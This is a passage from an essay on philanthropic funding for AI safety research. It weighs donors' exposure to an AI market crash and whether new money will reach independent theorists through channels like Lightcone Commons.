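Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Still, 0.1% of $100 billion is $100 million, almost three times what the LTFF gave away in nine years.

The money also depends on the success of the companies whose technology the researchers worry about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for a strategy meeting in October, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft said the chance was "not that low", reporting that the AI model Claude had estimated 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested making a proper forecast with AI systems, which they considered better at forecasting than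 people.

Chen, who runs Manifund, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth tied to AI. The two were expected to provide most of the first Lightcone round. A fall in AI shares would hurt new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI too. If Chen was right, an AI crash could reduce giving by nearly all the large funders of independent researchers at once, whereas FTX's collapse removed only one.

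One of Chen's commenters wondered whether this would matter much, because extra funding might be worth less if AI progress had stalled. That is plausible for urgent work, such as testing a model due for release next month, but less convincing for theory. If powerful AI arrived ten years later than expected, a slow research programme would have more time to produce something useful, so a year of a theorist's work could be worth more. A donor who cares about theory therefore has a good reason to keep some money in investments that don't depend on AI.

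### Will the new money reach unusual work?

Parikh, who had been advising new funds, wrote that in many ways there had never been a more exciting time to get involved in grantmaking. The LTFF's history gives some reason for optimism, since its bar for grants was lower in 2022, when money was plentiful. If new donors have more money than obvious places to give it, some may also lower their standards or look for stranger projects.

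Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects that unless someone intervenes, new donors will mostly choose safe organisations whose work is easy to understand, or hand their money to cautious, bureaucratic grantmakers who all make the same mistakes. He expects many to take a long time to give much away and to miss small or weird opportunities. The donors are busy, their expertise is in other fields, and they may fear that their friends will start treating them as a source of money.

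Mowshowitz is one of the platform's evaluators and earns a share of the money he directs, so he has a financial interest in persuading donors to use the platform. An evaluator who directed $3 million at the standard rate would earn $60,000, more than many of the stipends described above. But his prediction is consistent with Coefficient's shortage of staff time and its move towards larger grants.

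The two views are compatible, because conceptual research could get more money but a smaller share of the total. Suppose the field spends $400 million a year and 5% of it, or $20 million, goes to conceptual research. If the total rises to $4 billion and the share falls to 1%, conceptual research gets $40 million. Most of that might go to institutes that offer salaries, such as Resolution. Independent researchers could then be worse off even though funding for conceptual research had doubled.

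The extra money in 2022 reached unusual applicants because the LTFF already had managers willing to read their proposals. A new donor has no such managers, and a theorist could run out of savings before the donor hired any. This is the best argument for Lightcone Commons, where a donor can rely on an evaluator who has followed the subject for years. If one donor gave such an evaluator $500,000 for theory, the evaluator could fund ten independent researchers for a year at $50,000 each.
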